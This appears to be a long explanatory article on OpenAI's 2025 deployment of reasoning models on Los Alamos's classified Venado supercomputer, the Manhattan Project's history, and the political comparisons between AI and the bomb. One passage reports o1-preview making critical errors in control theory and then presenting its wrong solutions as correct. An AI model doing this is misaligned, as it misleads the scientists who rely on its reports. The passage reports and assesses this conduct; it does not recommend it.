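# OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Los Alamos and the national laboratories, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project

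## Los Alamos, its contractors and its computers, 1943 to 2024

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install reasoning models from OpenAI on Venado, its newest supercomputer, for national security research. (Reasoning models, here OpenAI's o1 and o3, are language models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.) OpenAI, in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), presented the agreement as one with the national laboratories generally, the 17 research laboratories that the US Department of Energy oversees. But Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs, so the news reminded people of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme of 1942 to 1946 that built them.

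### The Army, the university and the companies

American work on an atomic bomb started slowly. After Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, a small Uranium Committee spent several years on exploratory research. In the summer of 1942, the Army formally established the Manhattan Project and began to take over the work from the civilian office that had directed it (Lewis, *Trinity by the Numbers*, 2021). General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, picked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to head Project Y, the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that would design the weapon. Staff began arriving in March 1943. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract W-7405-ENG-36. That number appears on the cover of Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* and was still printed on the laboratory's technical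 reports in 1976.

Elsewhere, too, the government owned the plants and hired universities and companies, including DuPont and Union Carbide, to run them. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government used its war powers in early 1943 to acquire the land of about 1,500 residents. The Army Corps of Engineers and DuPont then built plutonium works on a site of roughly 600 square miles, with a construction camp that housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*.

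DuPont had been reluctant. It had made gunpowder in the First World War, and critics had called it a war profiteer ever since. According to the Nuclear Museum, it took a call from Roosevelt to win over the company's president, and DuPont then insisted on a fee of one dollar and on giving all patents to the US government. The narrative history *The Manhattan Project* puts the price at one dollar over actual costs and adds that DuPont vowed to leave the bomb business after the war. But according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the company later agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant on the same terms as Hanford: the government would pay every cost, including the salaries of DuPont's people on the job, DuPont would turn over all patents and discoveries, and the fee would be another dollar. The government had paid the first dollar only weeks before, because closing out the wartime contract had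 taken so long.

The patent terms were government policy and had little to do with DuPont's reputation. The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the project, has a volume on patents, with sections on standard clauses for contractors and on a presidential directive about controlling the project through patents. Wellerstein explains in *Atomic Patents* that the terms were partly meant to prevent any scientist or contractor from using ownership of an invention to influence the government's atomic policy. Groves told Szilard to sign over his patent rights or leave the project, and Szilard signed. Enrico Fermi's case lasted longer. His group in Rome had worked out in the 1930s how to slow neutrons, a process that most later uses of atomic energy needed, and *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) traces the quarrel over royalties from the war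 into the postwar years.

The Manhattan District listed cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for both construction and industrial work. These contracts covered the contractor's costs and added a fee agreed in advance; DuPont's had the same form, but with only a token fee. The government therefore bore the risk of an overrun. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the administrator of wartime science, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion, as the historian Wellerstein (2013) notes in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. Other totals are slightly higher, such as the $2.2 billion given in *The Manhattan Project*. At its peak, in June 1944, the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and the vast majority did not know what they were making.

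Los Alamos received only 4% of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, or about $80 million, while Hanford and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, together received around 80%. Wellerstein concludes that the project was less a scientific endeavour than a huge collaboration between the military, the civilian government, industrial contractors and academic scientists, with most of the effort going into engineering and construction.

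The whole project was secret, though Soviet spies still infiltrated it. Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds so that nobody would have to defend it before Congress. Officials turned away members who asked about it until they needed a few of them to approve larger sums. The project began as insurance against a German bomb and ended with two bombs dropped on Japan, with little discussion of the change in purpose.

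### A weapons laboratory without tests

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the Army's plants and laboratories. Its responsibilities for Los Alamos eventually passed to the Department of Energy, and within the department to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons and has three laboratories for that work: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia. Throughout these reorganisations, the government continued to hire an outside organisation to run Los Alamos. The University of California did so for six decades. In December 2005 the NNSA signed a new *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) with Los Alamos National Security, LLC, a company formed for the task. Another company, Triad National Security, LLC, now runs the laboratory. A company that installs something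 at Los Alamos therefore deals with a privately managed laboratory that has a federal purpose and federal funding.

The laboratory's work has changed more than its management. The Partial Test-Ban Treaty of 1963 pushed nuclear tests underground, where they cost more, and designers began to simulate each test on a computer first to avoid an expensive failure. The Cold War ended in 1991, and the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Most of the weapons in its stockpile date from the 1970s and 1980s and were not designed to last indefinitely.

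Stockpile stewardship means keeping nuclear weapons reliable through simulation and laboratory experiments instead of test explosions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020) describes how scientists first simulate a historical test and compare the result with the recorded data to check whether the code can be trusted. They then run the same code on circumstances that no test covered, such as a weapon whose parts have aged. Ageing makes the simulations computationally demanding because it introduces irregularities that only a detailed three-dimensional model can capture. From 1995, a joint programme of the three weapons laboratories paid for computers powerful enough to run such models. Charles McMillan was already comparing this work with the Manhattan Project when he was director of Los Alamos. The Next Platform quoted him as saying that the wartime challenge had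 been to build a weapon that worked, while the new one was to understand a weapon well enough to predict its performance without another test.

### Building, borrowing and buying computers

In the spring of 1943 the "computers" at Los Alamos were people. About a dozen volunteers, many of them wives of the scientists, did calculations on desk calculators. The group later grew to 25, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. Mary Frankel, their first supervisor, split each problem into small steps so several people could work on it at once. By the autumn they could not keep up with the work. Dana Mitchell, who handled the laboratory's procurement, had seen astronomers at Columbia University use IBM's punched-card accounting machines for scientific work, and suggested ordering some.

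The IBM machines arrived on 4 April 1944, according to Archer's *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (2021). IBM did not know where they were going and could not send anyone to install them, so Richard Feynman and two other physicists assembled them from wiring blueprints. An IBM technician whom the Army had drafted arrived a few days later at Los Alamos's request.

Feynman then raced the machines against the human computers, in April 1944 according to Lewis. Retellings often put the race in 1943, probably because the laboratory ordered the machines that year; the Department of Energy's *Computers* dates the purchase to September 1943. The people kept up for two days and then began to flag, but, in Feynman's words, "the IBM machines didn't get tired and could work three shifts."

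Their main job was to calculate implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it explodes. A deck of punched cards held the state of the imploding bomb at one instant. Operators ran the deck through about a dozen machine steps to advance the calculation by one small interval of time, then repeated the process. The first problem took three months. Feynman got permission to tell the soldiers running the machines what the work was for, and they began colour-coding the cards so that two or three problems could circulate at once, which cut the time to about three weeks. The group finished eight problems by the end of 1944 and 17 more in 1945. The results favoured the solid-core bomb that the laboratory exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945 over an early design with a hollow core.

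Besides selling standard equipment, IBM built the laboratory special multipliers in 1944 that could take three numbers at a time. Two of them could also divide, and no other customer had those two. IBM also equipped a new computing centre at Columbia to help with the classified work. The results came back by post without labels, so an outsider who opened the envelope could not have understood them.

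In December 1945, Los Alamos borrowed ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to find out whether a thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, was feasible. The University of Pennsylvania had built ENIAC to calculate artillery trajectories for the Army, and the mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to both ENIAC and Los Alamos, arranged the loan. The laboratory ran a million punched cards through the computer, but the results were largely inconclusive, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. ENIAC was also two thousand miles from Los Alamos, and programmers had to rewire it for every new problem.

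Los Alamos built its own computer, MANIAC, between 1949 and 1952, using a design derived from von Neumann's. It could read its program from cards or tape and perform up to 10,000 operations a second. MANIAC II followed later in the decade and was the last general-purpose computer the laboratory built. By the mid-1950s, renting or buying computers was better value. The laboratory had already leased two of the 19 IBM 701s ever made, the first of them in 1953. According to Seidel's *From Mars to Minerva*, IBM supplied 15 maintenance staff for its computers there.

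From then on the laboratory bought its computers, but it also had a good deal of influence over their design. Its scientists helped IBM design Stretch, which was the most powerful computer in the world when it reached Los Alamos in 1961. IBM had promised a machine 100 times as powerful as its earlier 704, but Stretch was only about 35 times as powerful. IBM's project manager later testified that the company had wanted backing from an organisation that could afford new technology, and that he could not recall thinking anyone else could provide it. In the mid-1960s the laboratory turned to Control Data Corporation, operating four of its 6600 machines and buying four of the faster 7600s, according to the timeline *History of LANL Computing*.

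Seymour Cray left Control Data in 1972 to found a company, and its first computer, the Cray-1, went to Los Alamos in 1976 for a free six-month trial. Livermore had wanted it too, but it had just taken delivery of two Control Data machines that proved useless for its work, and according to Lewis, Congress would not let the laboratory acquire another untested computer. Officials in Washington had drawn a similar lesson. Keller (1976), in *CRAY-1 Evaluation*, explains that computers of this class were so complex that the government's usual protections ran out before anyone could tell whether a machine worked, so the evaluation had to come before any decision to buy.

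To pass Los Alamos's tests, the Cray-1 had to run ordinary one-at-a-time calculations at least twice as fast as a CDC 7600, and operations on lists of 20, 100 and 500 numbers at least three, four and five times as fast. It also had to average four hours between failures. It passed every test, running the list operations 3.3, 4.5 and 5.1 times as fast and averaging about seven hours between failures in one sample month. About 89% of the failures came from memory errors, which the machine could not correct. Los Alamos sent it back, Cray added error correction to later models, and the laboratory bought five. The young company also benefited from having a famous weapons laboratory try its first product. Its first official customer was the atmospheric research centre NCAR, which paid $8.86 million for a machine that arrived in 1977, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*.

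Los Alamos continued to rely on private companies for its later computers. Los Alamos and IBM designed Roadrunner together, and in 2008 it became the first computer to sustain a million billion calculations a second. Hewlett Packard Enterprise won a $105 million contract for Crossroads, a system for the three weapons laboratories to share. Venado, inaugurated in 2024, runs on commercial chips from Nvidia.

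OpenAI offered a different kind of purchase in 2025. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who holds a copy of them can run the model. The copy at Los Alamos would also be out of the company's reach, because the laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer that year to a classified network, which is cleared for secret data and cut off from the public internet.

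## The agreement and the installation, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Los Alamos had worked together for more than six months before they announced the Venado agreement. Their first project concerned the dangers of AI in biology. In September 2024, Los Alamos scientists tried OpenAI's first reasoning model within days of its release.

### Testing the models in 2024

On 10 July 2024 the two organisations announced a study of whether GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, could help people carry out biology experiments in a laboratory. Earlier studies had covered only written tasks, and in those, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" to people looking for information that could lead to a biological threat. But someone who can describe an experiment may still fail to carry it out. GPT-4o could take in pictures and speech, so a beginner could point a camera at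 the equipment and ask what to do next. OpenAI (2024) planned to test both experts and novices on harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones, such as putting foreign genes into bacteria.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reported on a small pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They randomly assigned ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to two groups of five. One group could use o1 and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In early trials the team had used a version of ChatGPT that handled speech and video, but volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 and typed questions seemed to fix this, though users complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

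Each volunteer had to put a ring of DNA coding for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, grow them, get them to make the protein and prepare a sample for chemical analysis. The work took about three days, and most failures came on the second day, when volunteers had to grow the bacteria to the right density and switch on production. On the first attempt, three of the five volunteers with o1 finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who did not have it. The paper gives the totals after a second attempt as four and three, but the individual results it describes add up to only two for the internet group. The final difference was therefore one or two people. Experts had also helped volunteers who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the result consistent with uplift but not statistically significant.

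*The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter item from five months earlier, used stronger wording, stating that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The study had ten volunteers, too few to support this claim. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research and development programme, and OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked.

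The other evaluation was unplanned. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, while Los Alamos staff were at the University of Michigan for a research meeting. The next day the group asked nearly twenty researchers to try the model on a technical problem of their choice and report back by the following Wednesday. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 of these trials. Participants rated the model's solution acceptable or better in 80% of them and strong or better in 40%. Most thought the model was about as good an assistant as a master's or doctoral student, though few found its ideas very original.

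The individual trials are more informative than the scores. One researcher needed a calculation about random vectors on high-dimensional spheres to complete a proof. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not finish the calculation even with hints, but o1-preview solved it at the first attempt. A project on the geometry of colour took two days instead of an estimated two weeks, despite a sign error and a lot of debugging. In control theory, however, the model made critical errors and then kept presenting its wrong solutions as correct.

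The trial closest to the work of a weapons laboratory was in fusion, where lasers squeeze a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. In about ten rounds of simulation, o1-preview and GPT-4o both reached designs that released around 10^16 neutrons. The researcher had earlier got well past 10^18 with a conventional optimisation method, though its early designs had reached only 10^17. The models' reasoning worried the researcher more. In one case o1-preview recommended an additive because its higher X-ray emission would reduce the early heating of the fuel, when it would increase it. A physicist would see the mistake at once, but a user who knew more about AI than about physics, or who was in a hurry, might not.

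Pruet and colleagues did not present this as rigorous. The participants chose their own problems and marked the results themselves, on scales that no survey expert had checked. Still, all but one of them rated access to such models as important or essential for their teams, and Pruet and colleagues ended the report by calling for an effort on the scale of the reactors, accelerators and new agencies of the early Cold War. By January 2025 Jason Pruet, the report's first author, was directing the laboratory's National Security AI Office, and he spoke for it in the announcement about Venado.

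### Two accounts of one agreement

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025 at a meeting in Washington. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. OpenAI and Los Alamos each published an announcement that day. The two texts differ a good deal, but both list the same six hoped-for benefits in almost the same words, from treating disease to protecting the power grid.

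OpenAI described an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories" and mentioned their roughly 15,000 scientists, but its only definite commitment was to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share Venado, while OpenAI promised nothing specific to the other 14 laboratories.

Los Alamos National Laboratory did not mention Microsoft, but it disclosed that Venado would move to a classified network. OpenAI left out the move and described Venado as a machine designed for breakthroughs in materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics. The laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024) quotes an Nvidia executive listing the same uses when the machine was inaugurated. Anyone who read only OpenAI's announcement could reasonably have expected the model to be used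 for open science.

OpenAI said more about nuclear weapons than the laboratory, which wrote only of "national security research". OpenAI acknowledged that its models would support the laboratories' nuclear security programme, a use it called "highly consequential". It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. But it described the programme as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons around the world, and did not mention maintaining America's own warheads.

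The promise of review is also vague. OpenAI did not explain who would conduct the review, or whether it could refuse a use that the laboratory wanted. Neither party stated a price, a duration, or who would own the discoveries and software that scientists produced with the model. They did not give these details in their announcements of August and December 2025 either. The price of the Crossroads computer is public, but the announcements do not make clear whether Los Alamos paid OpenAI anything.

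Four weeks later, on 28 February, OpenAI went beyond the weapons laboratories for a day. About 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories tried its reasoning models, including o3-mini, on problems from their own fields, such as weather prediction and nuclear forensics. Los Alamos and Livermore took part, but Sandia did not. At Oak Ridge the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, likened AI development to the Manhattan Project, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hoped that AI would make scientists 10 or 100 times more effective. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts, or about 13 prompts per person, but gives no figures on how many of the answers were correct or useful.

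### A copy of o3 on a closed network

In May 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of o3 to Los Alamos by hand. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), an article for Vox, reports that OpenAI's representatives arrived under armed guard with the weights in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026, eight months after the delivery, so the description presumably comes from people who worked there. The laboratory made the classified use of o3 public on 28 August 2025, in an announcement that did not describe the delivery.

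The sources give different dates for Venado's move to a classified network. Keating puts it in August 2025 and writes that the new system served a wide range of research before then. But the first part of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published on 1 May, already described the move, and the laboratory wrote in its August announcement that it had taken place "earlier this year". The laboratory is the better source on its own machine, and its dates leave little time for o3 to have done unclassified work on Venado, if it did any.

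Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each joining an ordinary processor to a graphics processor, which handles the enormous number of multiplications in a language model. Another 920 Grace CPU chips contain only ordinary processors, with 144 cores each. Staff type questions at desktop computers, and the copy of the model on Venado sends back answers. Keating reports that using it is much like using ChatGPT at home, although officials would not let a visiting journalist put questions to the model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

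ChatGPT users send their questions to computers that OpenAI or its partners control, so the company can replace the model at any time and check how people use it. Venado has no such link to the company, so OpenAI cannot monitor the questions, and a newer model presumably has to arrive on physical media, as o3 did. Any review OpenAI does of how the model is used must depend on employees with security clearances and on what the laboratory shows them.

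Los Alamos National Laboratory said the uses included research on the ageing of plutonium and on "effective guardrails against biological threats", along with other national security research that it did not specify. Grider told Keating that scientists can take a simulated weapon, "give it the disease that we want" and blow it up in a thousand different ways. Mike Lang, who by then directed the National Security AI Office, hoped that AI could also help improve the weapons, for example by finding a high explosive that would not go off when dropped, or parts that were cheaper and safer to make.

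Venado simulates weapons with physics codes, while o3 works with text and program code. The model could help a scientist write a simulation or interpret the output, but neither the laboratory nor Keating explains how scientists combine the two in practice. Keating also describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as training data for AI, but does not say that anyone has trained o3 on them. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes, off any accessible network. The August announcement contains no results from o3, so the public evidence of what OpenAI's models can do for the laboratory's scientists still comes mainly from the 2024 trials, which used earlier models and unclassified problems.

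Other researchers lost the use of Venado. In its first year, one team had used it to train a model with 3 billion parameters to predict how five materials break: steel, aluminium, tungsten, shale and a plastic-bonded explosive. Other teams had worked on power grids, DNA and the treatment of disease. Mark Chadwick, the associate director responsible for computation, said that the laboratory had always planned to move Venado to the secure network, and that it did so quickly because AI was advancing so fast. According to Keating, the move cut off a number of projects that were still running.

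Keating does not name them, and the loss was probably uneven. The fracture team, for instance, ran most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, a separate computer for open science, and needed Venado mainly to generate training data and train its largest models. The team's work also had obvious uses in weapons design. Nick Generous, a Los Alamos scientist who worked on the biology study, said in Nextgov's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) that people can study national security problems at an unclassified level too. Scientists normally publish unclassified research, though, so outsiders can check it.

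### Later agreements and the next machines

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy, as one of the companies joining the Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun by executive order the month before to speed up science with AI. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), the memorandum lets the two sides share information, coordinate their work and discuss possible projects in areas such as fusion energy. It leaves the scope and rules of any project to later agreements. It therefore commits OpenAI to less than the January agreement did, although it covers the whole department.

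OpenAI made more definite promises on 22 July 2026 in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). It offered about 2,000 Genesis researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its programming tool, or about $2,000 each. It set aside another $3 million in computing credit for two large projects. One would look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures, and the other would map the scientific problems that AI can already help to solve with existing data. Researchers could also buy up to $10 million of usage at a 75% discount. These sums are all for OpenAI's own services and do not indicate the cost of the copy on Venado.

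It is also unclear which model Venado runs now. Los Alamos named o3 in August 2025, but NNSA (2025), in its version of the same announcement, referred only to "o-series reasoning models". In July 2026, OpenAI used the even vaguer term "advanced reasoning models". In an August 2026 factsheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still listed reasoning as something Venado was good for, along with materials discovery and energy security. If Venado still runs o3, the scientists there are using a model that arrived well over a year ago.

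Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two larger computers, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced them in October 2025 and expected both to be running in 2027 if Congress supplied the money. Mission will replace Crossroads and do only classified work. Vision will be open to unclassified research in fields such as materials, energy and medicine, which will restore some of the computing capacity that scientists lost when Venado moved.

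The dates have slipped since. In August 2025 the laboratory was planning a new AI machine for basic science in 2026, and in April 2026 Keating reported that Mission and Vision would both debut that summer. But on 16 July NNSA (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 for their full deployment. The laboratory expected only a first server for testing that summer, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Starlight, the first part of Mission, was to follow later in the year. Each new graphics processor should have over 12 times the AI performance of one in Venado.

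Neither the laboratory nor the NNSA mentioned OpenAI in connection with the new machines or said which machine would be finished first. Researchers without access to the classified network will therefore wait until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2028, for the full replacement of a computer they lost in 2025.

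## How the Manhattan Project entered the discussion, 2025 and 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos mentioned the Manhattan Project when they announced the Venado agreement in January 2025, but people had been comparing AI with the bomb for years. In 2019 Sam Altman told a New York Times reporter that OpenAI aspired to the Manhattan Project's level of ambition, and paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." Fox Business' *Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* repeats the remark. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. IIIM's *Laughable Madness* (2024) quotes and attacks the commission's recommendation that the defence secretary give the project priority for supplies.

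### The first reports

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* led with nuclear weapons and did not name the Manhattan Project. It described the whole partnership as "focused on reducing the risk of nuclear war", but OpenAI had used those words to describe only one of the programmes its models would support.

Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* got this right, and introduced the nuclear work as "perhaps controversially" part of the deal. It presented the deal mainly as an attempt to please the new administration, noting that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. It also quoted OpenAI's reference to a "long-standing tradition" of government working with private industry. OpenAI mentioned healthcare and energy, though DuPont's work at Hanford would have been an obvious example.

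The Washington Times (2025) connected the agreement with the Manhattan Project, reporting that Los Alamos began as a place to build an atomic bomb and that Oak Ridge also grew out of the project. *OpenAI And Los Alamos Lab Will Use AI For Nuclear Weapon Security* (Hale, 2025), published four days after the announcement, called Los Alamos "the spiritual home of the Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer" and mentioned *Terminator 3*, but assured readers that AI would not control the launch of nuclear weapons. These reporters based the link on the laboratory's past and the subject of nuclear weapons. None claimed that the agreement resembled the Manhattan Project in scale or organisation.

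### A race to win

On 28 February 2025, at the Oak Ridge session where scientists tried OpenAI's models, Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared AI development to the Manhattan Project in at least three wordings. OpenAI published his statement that AI development, like the Manhattan Project, was "a race that the United States must win". The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him announcing "the start of a new Manhattan Project" and adding that the country first had to "unleash our energy dominance". According to WPLN, a Tennessee radio station, he used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2" at a news conference that day, where he announced that the department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. Wright was therefore using the comparison to argue for producing more energy as well as for AI.

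Wright also credited the wartime work to experts from "the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Lab", although the department was not created until 1977. The department descends from the Manhattan Project, which helps explain why its officials like the comparison. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) thought that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly", but that some of the institutions the Manhattan Project left behind could still help with AI.

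The department repeated the claim on X, writing that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. The post's number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 29 May 2025. On 15 July Wright called the AI race "the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported.

Altman returned to the subject that month in a podcast interview with the comedian Theo Von, but sounded much less confident. Windows Central reported that he compared the development of GPT-5, OpenAI's next model, to the Manhattan Project and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask, "What have we done?" He also offered the transistor as a "less dramatic example", according to Benzinga. Altman was expressing unease, whereas Wright had used the bomb to promise victory. Unease can also be good publicity, because a company about to release a product benefits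 when people hear that its makers find it frighteningly powerful.

### The Genesis Mission and its money

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed the executive order that created the Genesis Mission. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy would build a platform combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models trained on that data. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would use the platform to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

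Trump attached no money to the order, which depended on "the availability of appropriations". The first funds came on 10 December, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced over $320 million. The money came from that year's tax and budget law and other appropriations, and paid for a shared computing service, a consortium to build scientific AI models, 14 robotics and automation projects and 37 awards for data and models. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told Congress that month that the mission was "Manhattan or Apollo-scale" and promised a greater return on taxpayers' spending on research (Department of Energy, 2025).

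The sums grew in 2026, but most of the increase was not new money from Congress. In July the White House announced $5 billion for AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, when total federal research funding was due to fall. That suggests some of it would come at the expense of other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) noted that Gil rejected reports that the department was diverting research funds to Genesis. By November, companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar services.

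The White House also asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft allowed about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, but Congress had not passed it by late November, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and said, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress."

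The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions after one year. Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in July that Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. These figures measure how much work has started, and it is too early to judge the mission by its discoveries.

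### Why a bomb?

In the week of the order, a CAFE essayist asked why Trump had chosen a programme that built a bomb over the Apollo programme or the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA. The essayist inferred that Trump wanted to treat competition in AI as a war, in which a president can take extraordinary measures. Coral (2024), in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, had already recommended the genome project as a model and called nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy.

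Trump's choice of words is weak evidence for that. The order gives another reason for the comparison, which is that the Manhattan Project was "a critical basis" for the Department of Energy and its laboratories, and they would run the new mission. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Wright mentioned both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke only of Apollo in a television interview that day.

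The essayist has a stronger point about Congress. Wartime officials hid the bomb's cost in the War Department's budget, whereas Congress openly voted for Apollo and the genome project. But Trump did not bypass Congress as Roosevelt had. The first Genesis money came partly from a law Congress had passed, and in 2026 legislators refused the larger request. The $5 billion from existing agencies is a better example for the essayist, because a presidential order, not a law, had set the goals it would serve.

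The essayist also doubted that the United States was competing for the right goal. China had deployed more than 295,000 industrial robots by 2024, against about 50,000 in the United States, and seemed to care more about manufacturing than about building the most powerful AI. This is a fair objection to Wright's speeches, but it applies less to the order, which mentions neither China nor artificial general intelligence and lists advanced manufacturing first among its priority fields.

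### Questions about Los Alamos

Matthew Gault, a journalist starting a two-year fellowship on AI and nuclear weapons, wrote about the Los Alamos deal in Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*. He quoted the department's post and asked whether Los Alamos staff were using language models in defence work, whether the systems would invent answers as ChatGPT does, and why "the nuke people" were selling AI to the public. The only history in the article is that Los Alamos built the bomb and that its parent department looks after the nuclear stockpile. Gault treated this as a reason to ask his questions and did not claim that it answered them.

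Los Alamos answered the first question in August 2025, when it disclosed the classified use of o3. The 2024 trials partly answered the second, because o1-preview presented wrong solutions as correct. Gault also asked how AI would affect deterrence, and quoted the general in charge of Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, on the advantages of using AI. That question is separate from the agreement, because a model that helps scientists study ageing plutonium has no part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

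### Dissent in 1945 and now

Klare (2025) treats Los Alamos as a lesson in recklessness in *Trump’s AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*. Klare defines an "Oppenheimer moment" as one in which officials release a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or adopting strict safeguards. By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered and many scientists opposed using the bomb on Japan, but the leaders of Los Alamos sped up their work. Klare sees the same decision in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aimed to remove obstacles to developing advanced AI.

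The parallel is loose. By Klare's own account, Oppenheimer knew that the bomb would kill huge numbers of people and lead other countries to build their own, so the problem in 1945 was hardly ignorance. Oppenheimer ran a laboratory and did not have the final say on using the bomb, while Trump controls federal policy on AI. The case for safeguards has to rest on evidence about AI, and Klare cites some that does not depend on the comparison, including language models' false answers and an unmanned naval vessel that capsized another boat near a California harbour.

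Another critic, Ross, answered the department's post a week later in the Common Dreams essay *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. Ross argued that wartime secrecy had suppressed scientists' objections, and called for a global effort to "democratize and demilitarize" technology instead of a race. The essay cites Leo Szilard, who drafted a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan, and Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist to resign from the project on ethical grounds.

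Secrecy did make dissent harder, but most of today's warnings about AI are public. Ross's own examples include Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google and spoke openly about the technology's dangers. The argument fits the classified work on Venado better than it fits AI in general. A Los Alamos scientist who found that o3 made dangerous mistakes in weapons research could tell colleagues with clearances but might not be free to publish the evidence.

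One of Ross's examples even counts in the wartime project's favour, because the physicists checked for a possible catastrophe before they went ahead. In 1942 some of them feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. The physicists then did the calculations in secret and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

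### A rival that had dropped out

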